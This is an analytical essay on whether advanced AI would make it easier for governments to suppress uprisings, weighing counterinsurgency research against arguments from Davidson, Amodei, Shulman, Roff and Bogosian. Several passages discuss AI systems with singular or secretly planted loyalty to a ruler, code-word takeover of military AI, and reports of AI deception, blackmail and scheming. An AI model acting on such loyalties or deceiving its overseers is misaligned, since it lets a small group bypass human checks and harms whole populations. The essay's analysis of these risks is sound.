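# Would advanced AI make it easier for a government to suppress an uprising? The argument and the record of counterinsurgency

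## What it takes to put down an uprising

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) or war disagree about whether advanced AI would make it easier for a government to suppress a revolt by its own citizens. Those who think it would expect cameras and software to find the rebels, and armed robots and drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another, so a few people can direct many) to defeat them without soldiers who might refuse orders. Those who think it wouldn't point to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite having far better technology than its opponents. Both sides rely on a view of what suppression requires, which soldiers and scholars had debated for decades before anyone considered the role of AI.

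### Uprisings, insurgencies and coups

An uprising is collective resistance, armed or unarmed, that aims to remove a government or end its control of a territory. It can be a month of mass demonstrations in a capital or a ten-year guerrilla war. The guerrilla war is an insurgency, a prolonged armed uprising by a weaker side that avoids open battle and hides among the population. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's joint doctrine, *Counterinsurgency* (2018), insurgents begin without the resources to confront a government directly, so they try to wear it down until it negotiates or until they are strong enough to defeat it in open battle.

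Counterinsurgency is the military, police and political effort to defeat an insurgency. Official definitions often include more than this. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Counter-Insurgency* (2023) includes an effort to "address core grievances" and promote legitimate governance, which makes one contested theory of how to win part of the definition. The NATO manual is also written with a visiting army in mind, one that helps a "host nation". A home government, which fights rebels in its own country, may not care about anyone's grievances and has no other country to withdraw to.

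Repression is a government's use or threat of force, arrest and surveillance to stop people from opposing it. It is broader than counterinsurgency because it also includes action against unarmed crowds and people who have not yet done anything.

Suppressing an uprising is different from staging a coup, in which people already inside the state seize control of it. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI-assisted power grabs at the research institute Forethought, described two kinds of coup in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers send units to take important buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains. Suppression begins with a government that holds power, however it gained it, and a population in which many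 people want it gone. People who stage a coup may then have to suppress the crowds who object.

### Four requirements

To put down an uprising, a government has to find its opponents, use enough force against them, get its security forces (soldiers, police, militias and intelligence services) to carry out its orders, and keep the economy and the administration running in the meantime.

Rebels and their helpers are hard to tell from the rest of the population because they look like everybody else. This is called the identification problem. *On "Other War"*, a 2006 review of counterinsurgency research by RAND, an American institute that has long advised the armed forces, treats reliance on the population as the central characteristic of insurgency. People shelter rebels out of sympathy, fear or both, and supply them with recruits, goods and better information than the government has. A government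 that can solve the identification problem can use selective violence, which targets particular people for what they did. Otherwise it has only indiscriminate violence, which falls on people because of where they live or what group they belong to.

Knowing where the rebels are does not help a government that cannot reach them. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter 2011), a study of Iraq, could assume that forces would reach them, because American and Iraqi troops who learned the site of a planned ambush or a weapons cache had the mobility and firepower to act on it, day or night. Governments facing rural insurgencies in Africa often lacked that mobility and firepower.

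Members of the security forces defect when they refuse to carry out repression, whether by disobeying, deserting or changing sides. Defection can spread very fast. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains why by drawing on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. An army whose members privately dislike a regime may obey it for years because each expects the rest to obey, then abandon it in a day once that expectation changes. The same logic plausibly applies beyond coups, to soldiers who face a crowd and wonder whether the next unit will shoot.

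A ruler with the army's full support can still fail if nobody else cooperates in running the economy and administration. Davidson's example is Ghana, where a military government faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic regime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that all governments rule by some mixture of consent, influence and coercion. Legitimacy, the population's belief that a government has the right to be obeyed, makes governing easier because people who accept a government pay their taxes and turn up to work without being forced.

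### Three schools of counterinsurgency

The oldest modern school holds that governments win by gaining popular support. RAND traces it to academics of the 1950s, many of them at a CIA-sponsored centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argued that poor countries were going through in a few years the economic upheavals that rich ones had absorbed over generations. In their view, when governments could not keep up, insurgents stepped in with promises and, later, with their own courts, taxes and social services. They therefore wanted governments to protect people from both sides' violence, raise living standards, extend political rights and curb corruption. Sir Gerald Templer, who led the British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, gave the approach its name, "winning the hearts and minds of the people". However, grievances exist nearly everywhere, so they do not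 predict well where civil wars break out, a point Berman and colleagues take from earlier work by James Fearon and David Laitin. Poverty and difficult terrain are better predictors.

A second school puts more weight on what civilians tell the government than on how they feel. It began with Leites and Wolf (1970), who argued in *Rebellion and Authority* that people in a war zone choose sides by calculating costs and benefits. Berman and colleagues turned the idea into a model with three players. The government chooses a level of public services, *g*, and how hard to hunt the rebels. The rebels choose how much violence, *v*, to attempt. The community moves last and decides whether to inform on the rebels anonymously. It has a preference for rebel control, *n*, which neither the government nor the rebels can observe. It informs when *g* + *v* is greater than *n*, that is, when the services it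 stands to gain and the violence it stands to escape outweigh its sympathy for the rebels. Berman and colleagues use the Iraqi province of Anbar as an illustration. Residents knew for years who the insurgents were, but the Americans, despite their firepower, did not. In 2006 local leaders began to share what they knew, and after a brief spike violence fell steadily through the end of 2007.

The paper tests the model on violence in Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. It finds that about $2.9 billion of small reconstruction projects reduced attacks, with most of the effect from 2007 on. This is decent evidence, but the far larger American reconstruction effort, at least $29 billion by the end of 2007, had little obvious effect. Also, 2007 was the year of the "surge" of American reinforcements, so services may have encouraged people to give information only where there were enough troops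 to protect them. The paper itself suggests that security and services work better together.

The coercion school doubts that good government defeats insurgents. In *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, a 2017 policy brief for International Security, Jacqueline Hazelton of the US Naval War College re-examined three campaigns cited as triumphs of good government, in Malaya, the Dhofar region of Oman and El Salvador. She found few or no reforms before the insurgents were defeated, and no rise in support for the government. In Malaya the British burned villages, forced about half a million civilians into camps and controlled their food, and deported more than 30,000 people. Hazelton argues that governments defeat insurgents by using force against civilians to cut off the rebels' supplies, and by making deals with rival elites (warlords, defectors, communal leaders) who bring their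 own fighters and intelligence. She later widened the study to five cases in *Bullets Not Ballots*.

Her cases are strong evidence against the claim that reform is necessary. They are much weaker evidence that brutality works, because she picked campaigns with a reputation for success, which cannot show how often equally brutal governments lost, as France did in Algeria. *Counterinsurgency Force Ratios* (Yi, 2018) compares Algeria with Britain's war in Kenya and finds torture and coercion on a large scale in both, though France lost and Britain won.

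In each school's account, the government gets its information from people. Under hearts and minds it persuades civilians to share what they know, and under brute force it forces them to. *Wars of None* (Meserole, 2018) points out that AI might let a government with enough sensors and computing power "bypass civilians altogether".

### The force ratio

The usual measure of how many people it takes to suppress an uprising is the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. The most commonly quoted figure is 20. It comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995), a RAND analyst's article on how large an American intervention would have to be to restore order in a foreign country.

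Quinlivan's main argument is that the size of the force needed depends on the number of inhabitants and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas. Hunting guerrillas in the jungle takes relatively few soldiers. Most of the work is guarding villages and towns, controlling movement and cutting the rebels off from supplies, and that work grows with the population. In his comparison, the United States in peacetime had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people. India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, which human rights groups accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, used a force of 5.7 per 1,000. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in both Malaya (111,000 soldiers and police for 5.5 million people) and Northern Ireland (32,000 for 1.6 million).

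At a ratio of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, the government of a country of 50 million would need a million of them, and they would have to stay loyal for as long as the revolt lasted.

The evidence for the number is weak. Quinlivan never called 20 a requirement. He wrote that his proposition was illustrated "rather than proven" by the cases, and that numbers were necessary but not sufficient. Of the seven cases he describes in any detail, only Punjab, Malaya and Northern Ireland were campaigns against insurgents. The figure became a rule in 2006, when the US Army and Marine Corps printed it as a minimum in their counterinsurgency manual. Yi notes that later doctrine dropped it.

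The best statistical support comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Kneece's *Force Sizing For Stability Operations* summarises its study of 41 conflicts, in which 16 troops per 1,000 people was associated with a 50 percent chance of success and 40 per 1,000 with a 75 percent chance. A government that followed the rule exactly would therefore have a slightly better than even chance. Even this result depends on how the analysts scored the wars and measured the population. They counted a campaign as a success if the government's side escaped military defeat, whatever the political outcome, and they rated as indecisive some wars that other researchers rate as losses. They also divided by the population of the area where the fighting took place instead of the whole country, which can greatly increase the ratio. Northern Ireland is at 20 per 1,000 in Quinlivan's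 article but above 50 in Kneece's chart.

The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) surveys studies that reached other answers, including the institute's own analysis of 83 cases, which found no correlation between troops per inhabitant and outcome. An Army study put the minimum at 2.8 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, rising with the level of violence. Jeffrey Friedman, who assembled the largest dataset, of 171 insurgencies, found that going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 raised the chance of success by less than 15 percent, with no marked change at 20. The Dupuy Institute prefers to count government troops per insurgent. By that measure, governments facing broadly popular insurgencies lost every time they had five or fewer troops per insurgent. But nobody counts insurgents reliably, which is why two of the other teams refused to use the measure.

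Yi adds that France exceeded 20 per 1,000 in Algeria and lost, while Britain won in Kenya with a single-digit ratio. The Kenyan figure is uncertain, since Kenya is also well above 20 in Kneece's chart.

For the country of 50 million, the published minimums range from 140,000 people to a million, and a government that wanted three-to-one odds would need two million. Quinlivan's reasoning is sounder than his number. Guarding and watching are local jobs that somebody has to do in every district, and a government that cannot staff them has to give up territory or find another way.

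### Two meanings of "advanced AI"

AI is one possible alternative, but people who argue about it tend to mean one of two quite different technologies.

One is AI that helps human forces, which is what governments have in 2026. Software matches a face to a name, sorts through intercepted messages, or guides a drone to its target. People still stand at the checkpoint, make the arrest and run the ministry. Even an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack, belongs in this category as long as people have to deploy, supply and repair it. This kind of AI mainly affects how well a government can find opponents and how much force each soldier can apply. It could shrink the million considerably, but the government would still need the remaining soldiers and officials to follow orders.

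The other is AI that could replace those people entirely, with machines that patrol, fight, repair one another, keep the records and do enough of the country's productive work that a strike would no longer do damage. No government has this. The strongest form of Davidson's argument in the AXRP interview, that a ruler could replace reluctant humans with machines far less likely to refuse orders, depends on it. So does any claim that a ruler would no longer be constrained by the need for obedience and a functioning economy.

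Past wars are useful evidence about AI that assists human forces, because armies have long been adding sensors, computers and aircraft, and the results are on record. They are little help in predicting what would happen if AI replaced those forces entirely, which nobody has tried. It is therefore a mistake to cite the fall of Kabul as evidence that an army of robots would fail, or to predict what a government could do next year by imagining that it has such an army. Many possible cases fall between assistance and full replacement, in which a government could manage with 100,000 loyal people where it once needed a million. Both the historical record and the arguments about replacement apply in part to those cases.

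## The case that AI would make suppression much easier

Most writers who expect AI to make repression much easier argue that rulers have always needed a great many people to hold down a population, and that machines could replace those people entirely. Several add an argument about surveillance, which depends less on technology that doesn't exist yet. The economics writer Noah Smith made the replacement argument in 2014, when it was speculation about drones, and by January 2026 the chief executive of a leading AI company was making it too.

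### Guns and people power

*Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, Smith's essay for the online magazine Quartz, describes how guns changed who held power. In Smith's account, noblemen who had trained all their lives to shoot from horseback ruled the battlefield in 1400, until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot one off his horse. In the Age of the Gun, as he calls the period that followed, military success depended on motivating large numbers of ordinary people. Smith acknowledges that this didn't always bring freedom, since people power also produced the tyrannies of Stalin and Mao. But he thinks even those rulers had to win hearts and minds to keep power, and that their regimes softened once people saw through them. If autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry "at any scale", a tyranny that relied on them could ignore public opinion. Smith worried most about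 rich people with private drone armies, but his reasoning applies equally to a government.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, traces the idea further back. It argues that the age of the armoured horseman favoured autocracies because they could supply these heavily trained fighters more easily than democracies could. Gunpowder made numbers matter more again, and a knight in his castle could no longer count on putting down a peasant revolt. The post presents this as one of three standard explanations for the rise of democracy. The other two are that citizens will pay higher taxes to a state they feel they own, and that elections let a movement strong enough to win a civil war take power without fighting one. In July 2026, *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* in Small Wars Journal similarly compared today's turn to cheap autonomous weapons with the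 decline of the feudal knight, which gave rise to the conscript army and the modern state.

This is shaky history. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that pikes, longbows and guns had convincingly beaten cavalry by about 1500 without bringing democracy. Another argued that power spreads when an army needs a large class of skilled fighters, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, and that untrained peasants with guns are too easy to replace to have much bargaining power. Smith himself describes long delays between new weapons and social change in *The future of war is the future of society*, his 2025 return to the subject. Cannon and muskets came a century before the enormous armies of the 1600s, which states could field only after they had learned to tax and borrow on a new scale.

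These objections do not refute the more modest claim that rulers have to bargain with the people they need in order to fight, and that claim is enough for the argument about AI.

### The argument in five premises

No single author sets the whole argument out step by step. Assembled from its main statements, it has five premises:

1. Rulers depend on many people to use force on their behalf. This is a claim about every government that exists today.
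2. Their dependence restrains them, because those people expect something in return and can refuse. This too is about the present and the past.
3. Machines can take over the work of those people. Drones and software already do some of it, but the argument needs machines that do nearly all of it, and those belong to the future.
4. Developers can build the machines to obey one person or a small group. Military AI already follows its operators' instructions. The premise becomes important only with future systems that could police a country without human soldiers.
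5. Surveillance can stop opponents before they organise. Today's systems do part of this. The strong version, in which almost nobody escapes notice, is about future ones.

If all five hold, a ruler could put down nearly any uprising without the consent of the soldiers or the public.

The argument has two independent routes to that conclusion. A ruler might replace soldiers with robots, or might use surveillance to keep opposition so small that the existing human police could deal with it. Showing that robot soldiers are decades away therefore answers only the first route.

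### What rulers pay for obedience

Heather Roff, a researcher who writes on autonomous weapons, made the political half of the argument in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations. She began with a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which leaders last as long as they satisfy a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in office. Leaders satisfy these people with money, status and favours. Autonomous weapons need no such rewards and have no political views that could change. A leader who could automate surveillance and violence might stop rewarding much of the coalition and intimidate its members instead. Roff therefore expected authoritarian governments to want these weapons more for use at home than against other states, and thought that those unable to develop them would buy them, openly or on the black market.

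Roff considered two objections. The first is that every leader needs a bureaucracy, and bureaucrats want rewards too. She replied that all past systems of terror relied on people, whom she called "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so we can't judge from those systems how one without such people would fare. The second is that terrorised populations eventually rise up. She wrote that they may or may not, depending on the type of regime, its technology and its access to free resources and foreign aid. This answer is weaker, because it concedes that the weapons alone would not decide the outcome.

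A reader's comment under Roff's post describes a version that needs much less technology. A government with remotely operated riot-control robots could employ fewer operators than it now employs riot police, put them in a handful of buildings, keep a digital record of what each one did, and post a few armed loyalists to watch them. With no officers in danger, it could also rely more on nonlethal force, which would leave the protesters with fewer martyrs. The ruler would still depend on the operators, but they would be few, unarmed and easy to supervise. This is the most plausible near-term form of the argument, between the assistance that exists now and complete replacement.

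Two restraints on governments would weaken in these scenarios. Soldiers can refuse a particular order, and a government has to be careful how badly it treats the communities it recruits them from. A footnote to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that rulers have long been able to get round the second restraint by recruiting police from a different ethnic group, one that resents the local population enough to be brutal. Autonomous weapons would give every ruler a virtually unlimited supply of forces with no ties to the local population, and these forces would also be hard to bribe.

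Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points to the same restraint in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He also worries about democracies, which have laws and norms against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens. A small group with AI tools might get around those protections because it would need so few people to go along.

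Sometimes the ruler is the one who is reluctant to use force. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the consequences of advanced AI, gave the example of Mikhail Gorbachev in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Gorbachev wanted to preserve the Soviet Union but would not use violence to do it. Shulman imagines a ruling party that uses AI to raise its officials' scores on an index of loyalty, until the next leader is someone who really believes the party line. He adds that this might make the party's leaders delusional.

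These writers mostly assume that the need for willing soldiers has restrained rulers. They say little about how often soldiers have refused to fire.

### Replacing the soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how AI could replace the people a ruler depends on. The paper is about seizing power, but much of its reasoning also applies to keeping it. Rulers need soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI would let a ruler replace all of them with systems that have singular loyalty, meaning that they obey one person or small group above the law or the institution. Strikes and civil disobedience might then lose their force because AI could do the work of the people who walked out, though that depends on how much of the economy machines could run. Eventually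 the ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped with the takeover, and would no longer depend on anyone.

The paper includes a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate. Todd thinks this could fall below $1 once factories make robots in large numbers. The rule of 20 per 1,000 implies a million guards for a country of 50 million. If each guard worked 1,800 hours a year, about the American average, the same hours of robot time would cost roughly $32 billion a year at the higher rate and less than $2 billion at the lower one. At the lower rate, even a fairly poor government could afford to guard every village. But these are prices for an hour of a robot's time, regardless of what the robot can do, and Davidson and colleagues say that robots able to match people at every task would take significant further progress.

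They also point out that an army need not be fully automated to be dangerous, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other units from intervening. Partial automation would help a government facing a revolt less than it would help a coup plotter, because the government has to keep watch over every district for years, while the plotter has to hold the capital for a few days.

Another of their arguments does not depend on robots. Governments often have legal powers that they barely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let them use those powers in full and, if they chose, mainly against their opponents. They could, for example, carry out more tax audits and permit inspections. Software that reads documents could do much of this work.

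These writers are fairly careful about when machines could replace soldiers. Shulman said in 2024 that the problem of automated armies was "not particularly applicable to current systems". AI was making soldiers somewhat more effective, he said, but nobody had an army of tanks, planes and robots that did its own maintenance. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they described required AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. Amodei thought in January 2026 that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields might be only one or two years away. His definition doesn't include a body, though. Such AI could control existing robots and help design new ones, but someone would still have to build millions of them, so robot police might not arrive as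 soon as the software.

Drones have advanced furthest in Ukraine, and Smith's 2025 essay calls his old prediction, which many people had scoffed at, "utterly vindicated" there. He quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reported that drones caused most daily casualties and, together with artillery, had turned the 20 to 25 kilometres around the front line into a "kill zone". But Smith notes that people were still flying the drones, so the enemy could jam the link between pilot and machine, pilots had to work fairly near the front, and a shortage of skilled pilots limited how many drones an army could use at once. He expects autonomy to remove all these limits, and reports that Ukraine has already experimented with autonomous swarms. The war is strong evidence that cheap drones can kill soldiers in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about suppression, since both sides are armies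 with factories behind them and neither is using its drones to govern a hostile city.

### Whom the machines would obey

Davidson and colleagues expect a good deal of pressure on developers to make military AI follow the law, but they give several reasons why it might obey a leader anyway. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can demand obedience on that ground. In a crisis, an army may deploy systems before testing them properly. Developers may also be vague about when a machine should refuse an order, because such rules are hard to write. In one of the paper's scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

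Current practice makes this more likely. According to the paper, military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. That is sensible while the operators can refuse, but if they are removed and nothing else changes, whoever gives the orders has an army that never disobeys. Shulman concludes that automated forces would need to be able to reject illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist anyone who tried to reprogram them illegally. Davidson and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, which they describe as speculative, that would forbid autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens. The rule is designed so that only the human army could deal with a domestic insurrection, which means the ruler would still need willing soldiers.

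These writers' own warnings also weaken their argument about obedience. Amodei says there is "ample evidence" that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that developers have seen. Davidson and colleagues worry about secret loyalties, which a developer could plant in a system long before any army bought it, and about hackers who exploit a flaw that most of a country's military systems share. Shulman describes a contractor that could take control of the US military by giving a code word. A ruler who replaced a million soldiers with a million copies of the same software would face one very large risk of disobedience instead of many small ones. This might well deter a cautious dictator, but it would do little to help rebels, because the person best placed to take over the machines would be a general or an AI executive,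 with no particular reason to hand power to the rebels.

### Finding opponents before they organise

The surveillance argument is about the identification problem. A government that could pick out a few hundred organisers before they recruited anyone wouldn't need a million guards of any kind.

Amodei makes the boldest version of this argument. He writes that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, then read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It might list everyone who disagrees with the government on any issue, including people who had never said so. It could also follow billions of conversations among millions of people and detect disloyalty forming in a town or profession, so that the government could stamp it out before it grew. He adds that personalised propaganda from AI companions people have used for years could reduce the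 number who want to rebel.

He also gives a more modest example, which is more persuasive because it needs so little new technology. The US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution. Until recently this would have been pointless, because nobody could have listened to it all. AI could transcribe and interpret the recordings and build a picture of most citizens' loyalties. In the past, people were protected largely because governments had too few listeners, much as a shortage of clerks kept governments from using all their legal powers.

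Roff had already connected the two halves of the argument by imagining weapons that use facial recognition and data on people's movements and social media, and that learn to recognise new threats as they operate. Amodei describes a future swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could suppress dissent "by following around every citizen". He regards China's existing surveillance, including its use against the Uyghurs, as an early stage of the same development, on a much smaller scale than AI would allow.

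A list of everyone who disagrees with the government would include many people who will never rebel. If half the population dislikes the ruler, the police would still have to work out which few thousand of them were going to act. The argument therefore depends on AI that can predict behaviour as well as opinion, or on a government willing to punish people for their opinions on an enormous scale.

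The case also depends on the population having no comparable AI. Opponents might get their own drones or use AI to protect their communications. Amodei argues that such defences work only for people whose AI is about as powerful as the government's, and he assumes that ordinary populations won't have it. He writes that rival states with equally good AI might hold one another in check while each continued to repress its own people. If AI as good as the government's were widely available, this part of the case would be much weaker. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* is less sure that governments would be safe, and suggests that mass protests may become easy to ignore while individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems.

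### Vietnam and Afghanistan

People who hold this view tend to accept that American technology failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and dispute what that implies.

Smith even uses Afghanistan and Iraq to support his case. He writes that bombers, tanks and artillery can destroy infantry, but cost so much that men with cheap rifles can make a long war unaffordable. On this account, American technology failed because it was expensive, and drones that cost less than infantry would give the government the cost advantage. The LessWrong post makes a similar argument. It cites "Arithmetic on the Frontier", Rudyard Kipling's poem about the cost of sending imperial troops against local fighters, and says the poem applies nearly as well to America's recent wars in the Middle East, but doubts that it will continue to apply.

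The premises about surveillance and soldiers suggest two further replies. American forces often couldn't tell who the insurgents were, as in Anbar, so those wars show what happens to a well-armed government that hasn't solved the identification problem. They were also fought by human soldiers, whom the United States had to recruit, pay and bring home. A third reply is that the campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan never threatened the survival of the United States, as one commenter on the LessWrong post observed. The United States therefore had far less reason to keep fighting than a ruler facing an uprising at home would have.

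Each of these replies rests on a prediction that AI, or fighting at home, would remove something that hampered the Americans. This is a fair way to argue about full replacement, though it means the prediction has no track record. The argument is much weaker for a government that has only the technology of 2026 and still needs people to fly its drones and hold its villages.

Smith's point about cost also has a gap, because a government that can kill fighters cheaply may still be unable to control a country cheaply. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, one critic argued that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or drive out everyone living nearby. Another commenter replied that this willingness might be the crux of the disagreement.

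## The case that insurgents would still be hard to defeat

Sceptics draw the opposite lesson from Vietnam and Afghanistan, where lightly armed insurgents outlasted the best-equipped army in the world. If helicopters, bombers and satellites couldn't beat those insurgents, they argue, it isn't obvious why drones and facial recognition would. The argument is most familiar from the American gun control debate, where it usually isn't about AI.

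### Rifles against F-15s

In June 2021 President Joe Biden, announcing measures against gun crime, said that people who wanted to take on the government would "need F-15s and maybe some nuclear weapons" (White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden and Attorney General Garland on Gun Crime Prevention*, 2021). Kabul fell to the Taliban less than two months later. *The Taliban's Lightning Victory Should Teach Joe Biden Something* (2021), an article on the conservative website RedState, pointed out that the Taliban had no F-15s or nuclear weapons and little body armour, yet had just beaten an army on which the United States had spent some $88 billion.

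Gun-rights writers have argued for years that insurgents are hard to defeat. Bearing Arms' *What good is it for citizens to have guns* (2014) explains this as asymmetric warfare, in which the weaker side keeps its fighters away from the enemy's best weapons and attacks where the enemy is weak. It predicts that any attempt at tyranny in America would set off the largest insurgency of modern times, and cites Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan as evidence that the United States fights insurgencies badly. PJ Media (2017) quotes a column that says the Taliban, whom it calls "Afghan Bubbas", had frustrated a nuclear power with Kalashnikovs and bolt-action rifles from the Second World War.

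These writers are right that the losing side had the better weapons, but rifles explain little of what they describe. RedState's writer thinks the Afghan government fell because the Taliban were more popular, and because Afghan soldiers had never believed in what the Americans wanted them to fight for and made peace with the Taliban once the Americans left. That explanation is about legitimacy and defection, and Verdict's *Reflections on Insurrections* (2017) includes a similar one. A reader answered the question of how rebels could beat a modern military by saying that the armed forces recruit heavily from places friendly to Donald Trump, so many soldiers might join the rebels. If the rebels' best hope is that soldiers will change sides, their case depends on a possibility that robot soldiers would remove.

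How well insurgents are organised also matters. In a debate on OUPblog between the legal scholars Mark Tushnet and Saul Cornell, one point was that citizens organised as militias have had a real military effect, while individuals acting alone probably wouldn't. The Taliban were an organisation with commanders and two decades of practice, which people don't gain just by owning rifles.

A better argument for private guns is that they can deter a government even if the citizens would lose. The legal scholar Nelson Lund wrote in 1987 that governments weigh the benefits of using force against the expected drawbacks, so anything that adds to the drawbacks makes force a little less likely. The *Testimony of Dudley Brown* (2026), which the president of the National Association for Gun Rights gave to a US Senate committee, makes the point more bluntly: "A disarmed people protest at the government's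 pleasure." But much of the harm that armed citizens can do to a government comes from killing its soldiers and police. If the government sent machines, it would be risking equipment instead, and the same rifles would deter it less.

### A more careful version, with a concession

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017 against campaigns to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 he expanded it into a long essay, *On AI Weapons*, which is mostly about accidents and wars between states. Its short discussion of rebellion contains most of the arguments later sceptics have made.

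Bogosian doubts that the new firepower would change much. Rebels could get AI of their own, and they have rarely tried to match a government's heavy weapons anyway, relying instead on political and tactical openings. Machines may also provoke a backlash. Here Bogosian draws on a statistical study by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, which found that more mechanised armies do worse against insurgents, and infers that autonomous weapons would probably not help most fragile states either, "unless they were significantly more capable than humans". That exception doesn't weaken the argument about the AI of 2026, which assists human forces, but it considerably weakens the argument about machines that could replace them.

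The essay also argues that a military that replaces its crews with specialised machines may have fewer people to spare for guarding the regime. When a crowd gathers outside the presidential palace, a government can give rifles to an artillery crew and post them at the gates, but it can't do that with an automated system for shooting down incoming shells. This is a fair point about most existing automated weapons, but it wouldn't apply to general-purpose robots, which a ruler could move to the gates as easily as a gun crew.

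Bogosian concedes that developers could build AI that blindly obeys the state or its leader, and that the leader could use it against rebellions when human police and soldiers would stand down. Bogosian considers this a real change and gives recent examples of what it would prevent. Soldiers who broke away from their governments helped the revolutions in Sudan and Armenia that began in 2018, and in 2019 the police and army made Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, step down. Like Davidson and colleagues, Bogosian would forbid autonomous weapons from targeting a country's own people.

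The essay concludes that there is only weak reason to expect autonomous weapons to make revolutions harder, but also a "noteworthy tail risk of serious autocracy", an unlikely but very bad outcome. Bogosian moved a little towards the other side in the comments, after a reader objected that decent but weak governments couldn't afford many of these weapons. Bogosian did not accept that argument as it stood, but agreed that liberal states would be less willing to use the weapons to police their own people, so bad regimes would gain disproportionately in stability.

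### Whether rebels would get AI too

A commenter on Bogosian's earlier post generalizes the point about rebels' AI, arguing that new military technology has seldom shifted power from one type of group to another because rivals adopt it too, so we should start out doubting any prediction that it will. This rule is incompatible with Smith's history of the gun, in which the gun shifted power from noblemen to anyone who could raise a large army. Peasants did eventually get guns, but the rule also seems too strong for technology that works only at great scale or expense, such as B-52 bombers, which guerrillas never got.

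One of the main disagreements between the two camps is whether AI is more like the gun or the bomber. Meserole describes both futures. In one, AI becomes a cheap commodity, and insurgents use free software and shop-bought drones to build weapons nearly as good as a government's. In the other, AI favours actors with greater scale, and a regime supplied by a great power quickly unravels rebel networks. He expects some of each, with insurgencies growing stronger in weak or failing states and having less room to operate elsewhere. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* reports that several scholars of autonomous weapons, including T.X. Hammes and Paul Scharre, expect these weapons to favour the weaker side.

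Bogosian's own essay casts some doubt on the idea that rebels would keep up. It argues that terrorists would struggle to get military targeting software, and notes that Syrian insurgents weren't running the US Army's command system. Rebels would presumably have the same trouble. The essay responds that people can adapt civilian technology, which is true, but the government would still have military AI as well as civilian AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that armed groups can get AI from open downloads and commercial services, but that these provide "only the technology itself", so the groups would still need people who know how to use it in a war.

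The gap between governments and rebels may be even bigger in data than in software. A face-matching program is most useful to whoever owns the cameras and the register of identity photographs. Rebels can download the program, but to get the photographs they would have to steal the register or have a contact in the ministry.

### Legitimacy and the veto of a hostile population

The sceptics in the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* put less weight on who has the better machines. The most persistent of them argues that the hard part of an occupation is winning legitimacy, and that a government fighting a civil war has to do the same at home. Even a ruler who can identify all his opponents gains nothing by killing them if the survivors won't work for him, because a modern economy produces very little without cooperation. The critic writes that only a dense presence of riflemen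 and police has worked so far, and that robots are no better than riflemen at persuading people.

Another commenter replied that, on the post's own argument, rulers might stop needing persuasion. If robots can hold the mines and build more robots, popularity no longer has much to do with military or economic strength. The critic who had doubted that robots could secure a mine answered that military strength is several different things, and the enemy, not the ruler, picks which of them to test. A ruler may care only about the mine, but insurgents can attack whatever the mine depends on until he has to control the whole district, and protesters can force him to do the same in a city.

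This is the sceptics' best argument, because it explains why better weapons might fail again and doesn't depend on rebels having good ones. It has two weaknesses. First, legitimacy may be less necessary than sceptics think. The governments in Hazelton's cases won without any rise in support, and Military Strategy Magazine contrasts the Western emphasis on legitimacy with campaigns that rely far more on force, such as Sri Lanka's northern offensive of 2008–2009. Second, most of the work riflemen do to hold a district, as Quinlivan described it, is guarding places and controlling movement. If success depends on the density of forces, cheap robots could supply it without persuading anyone.

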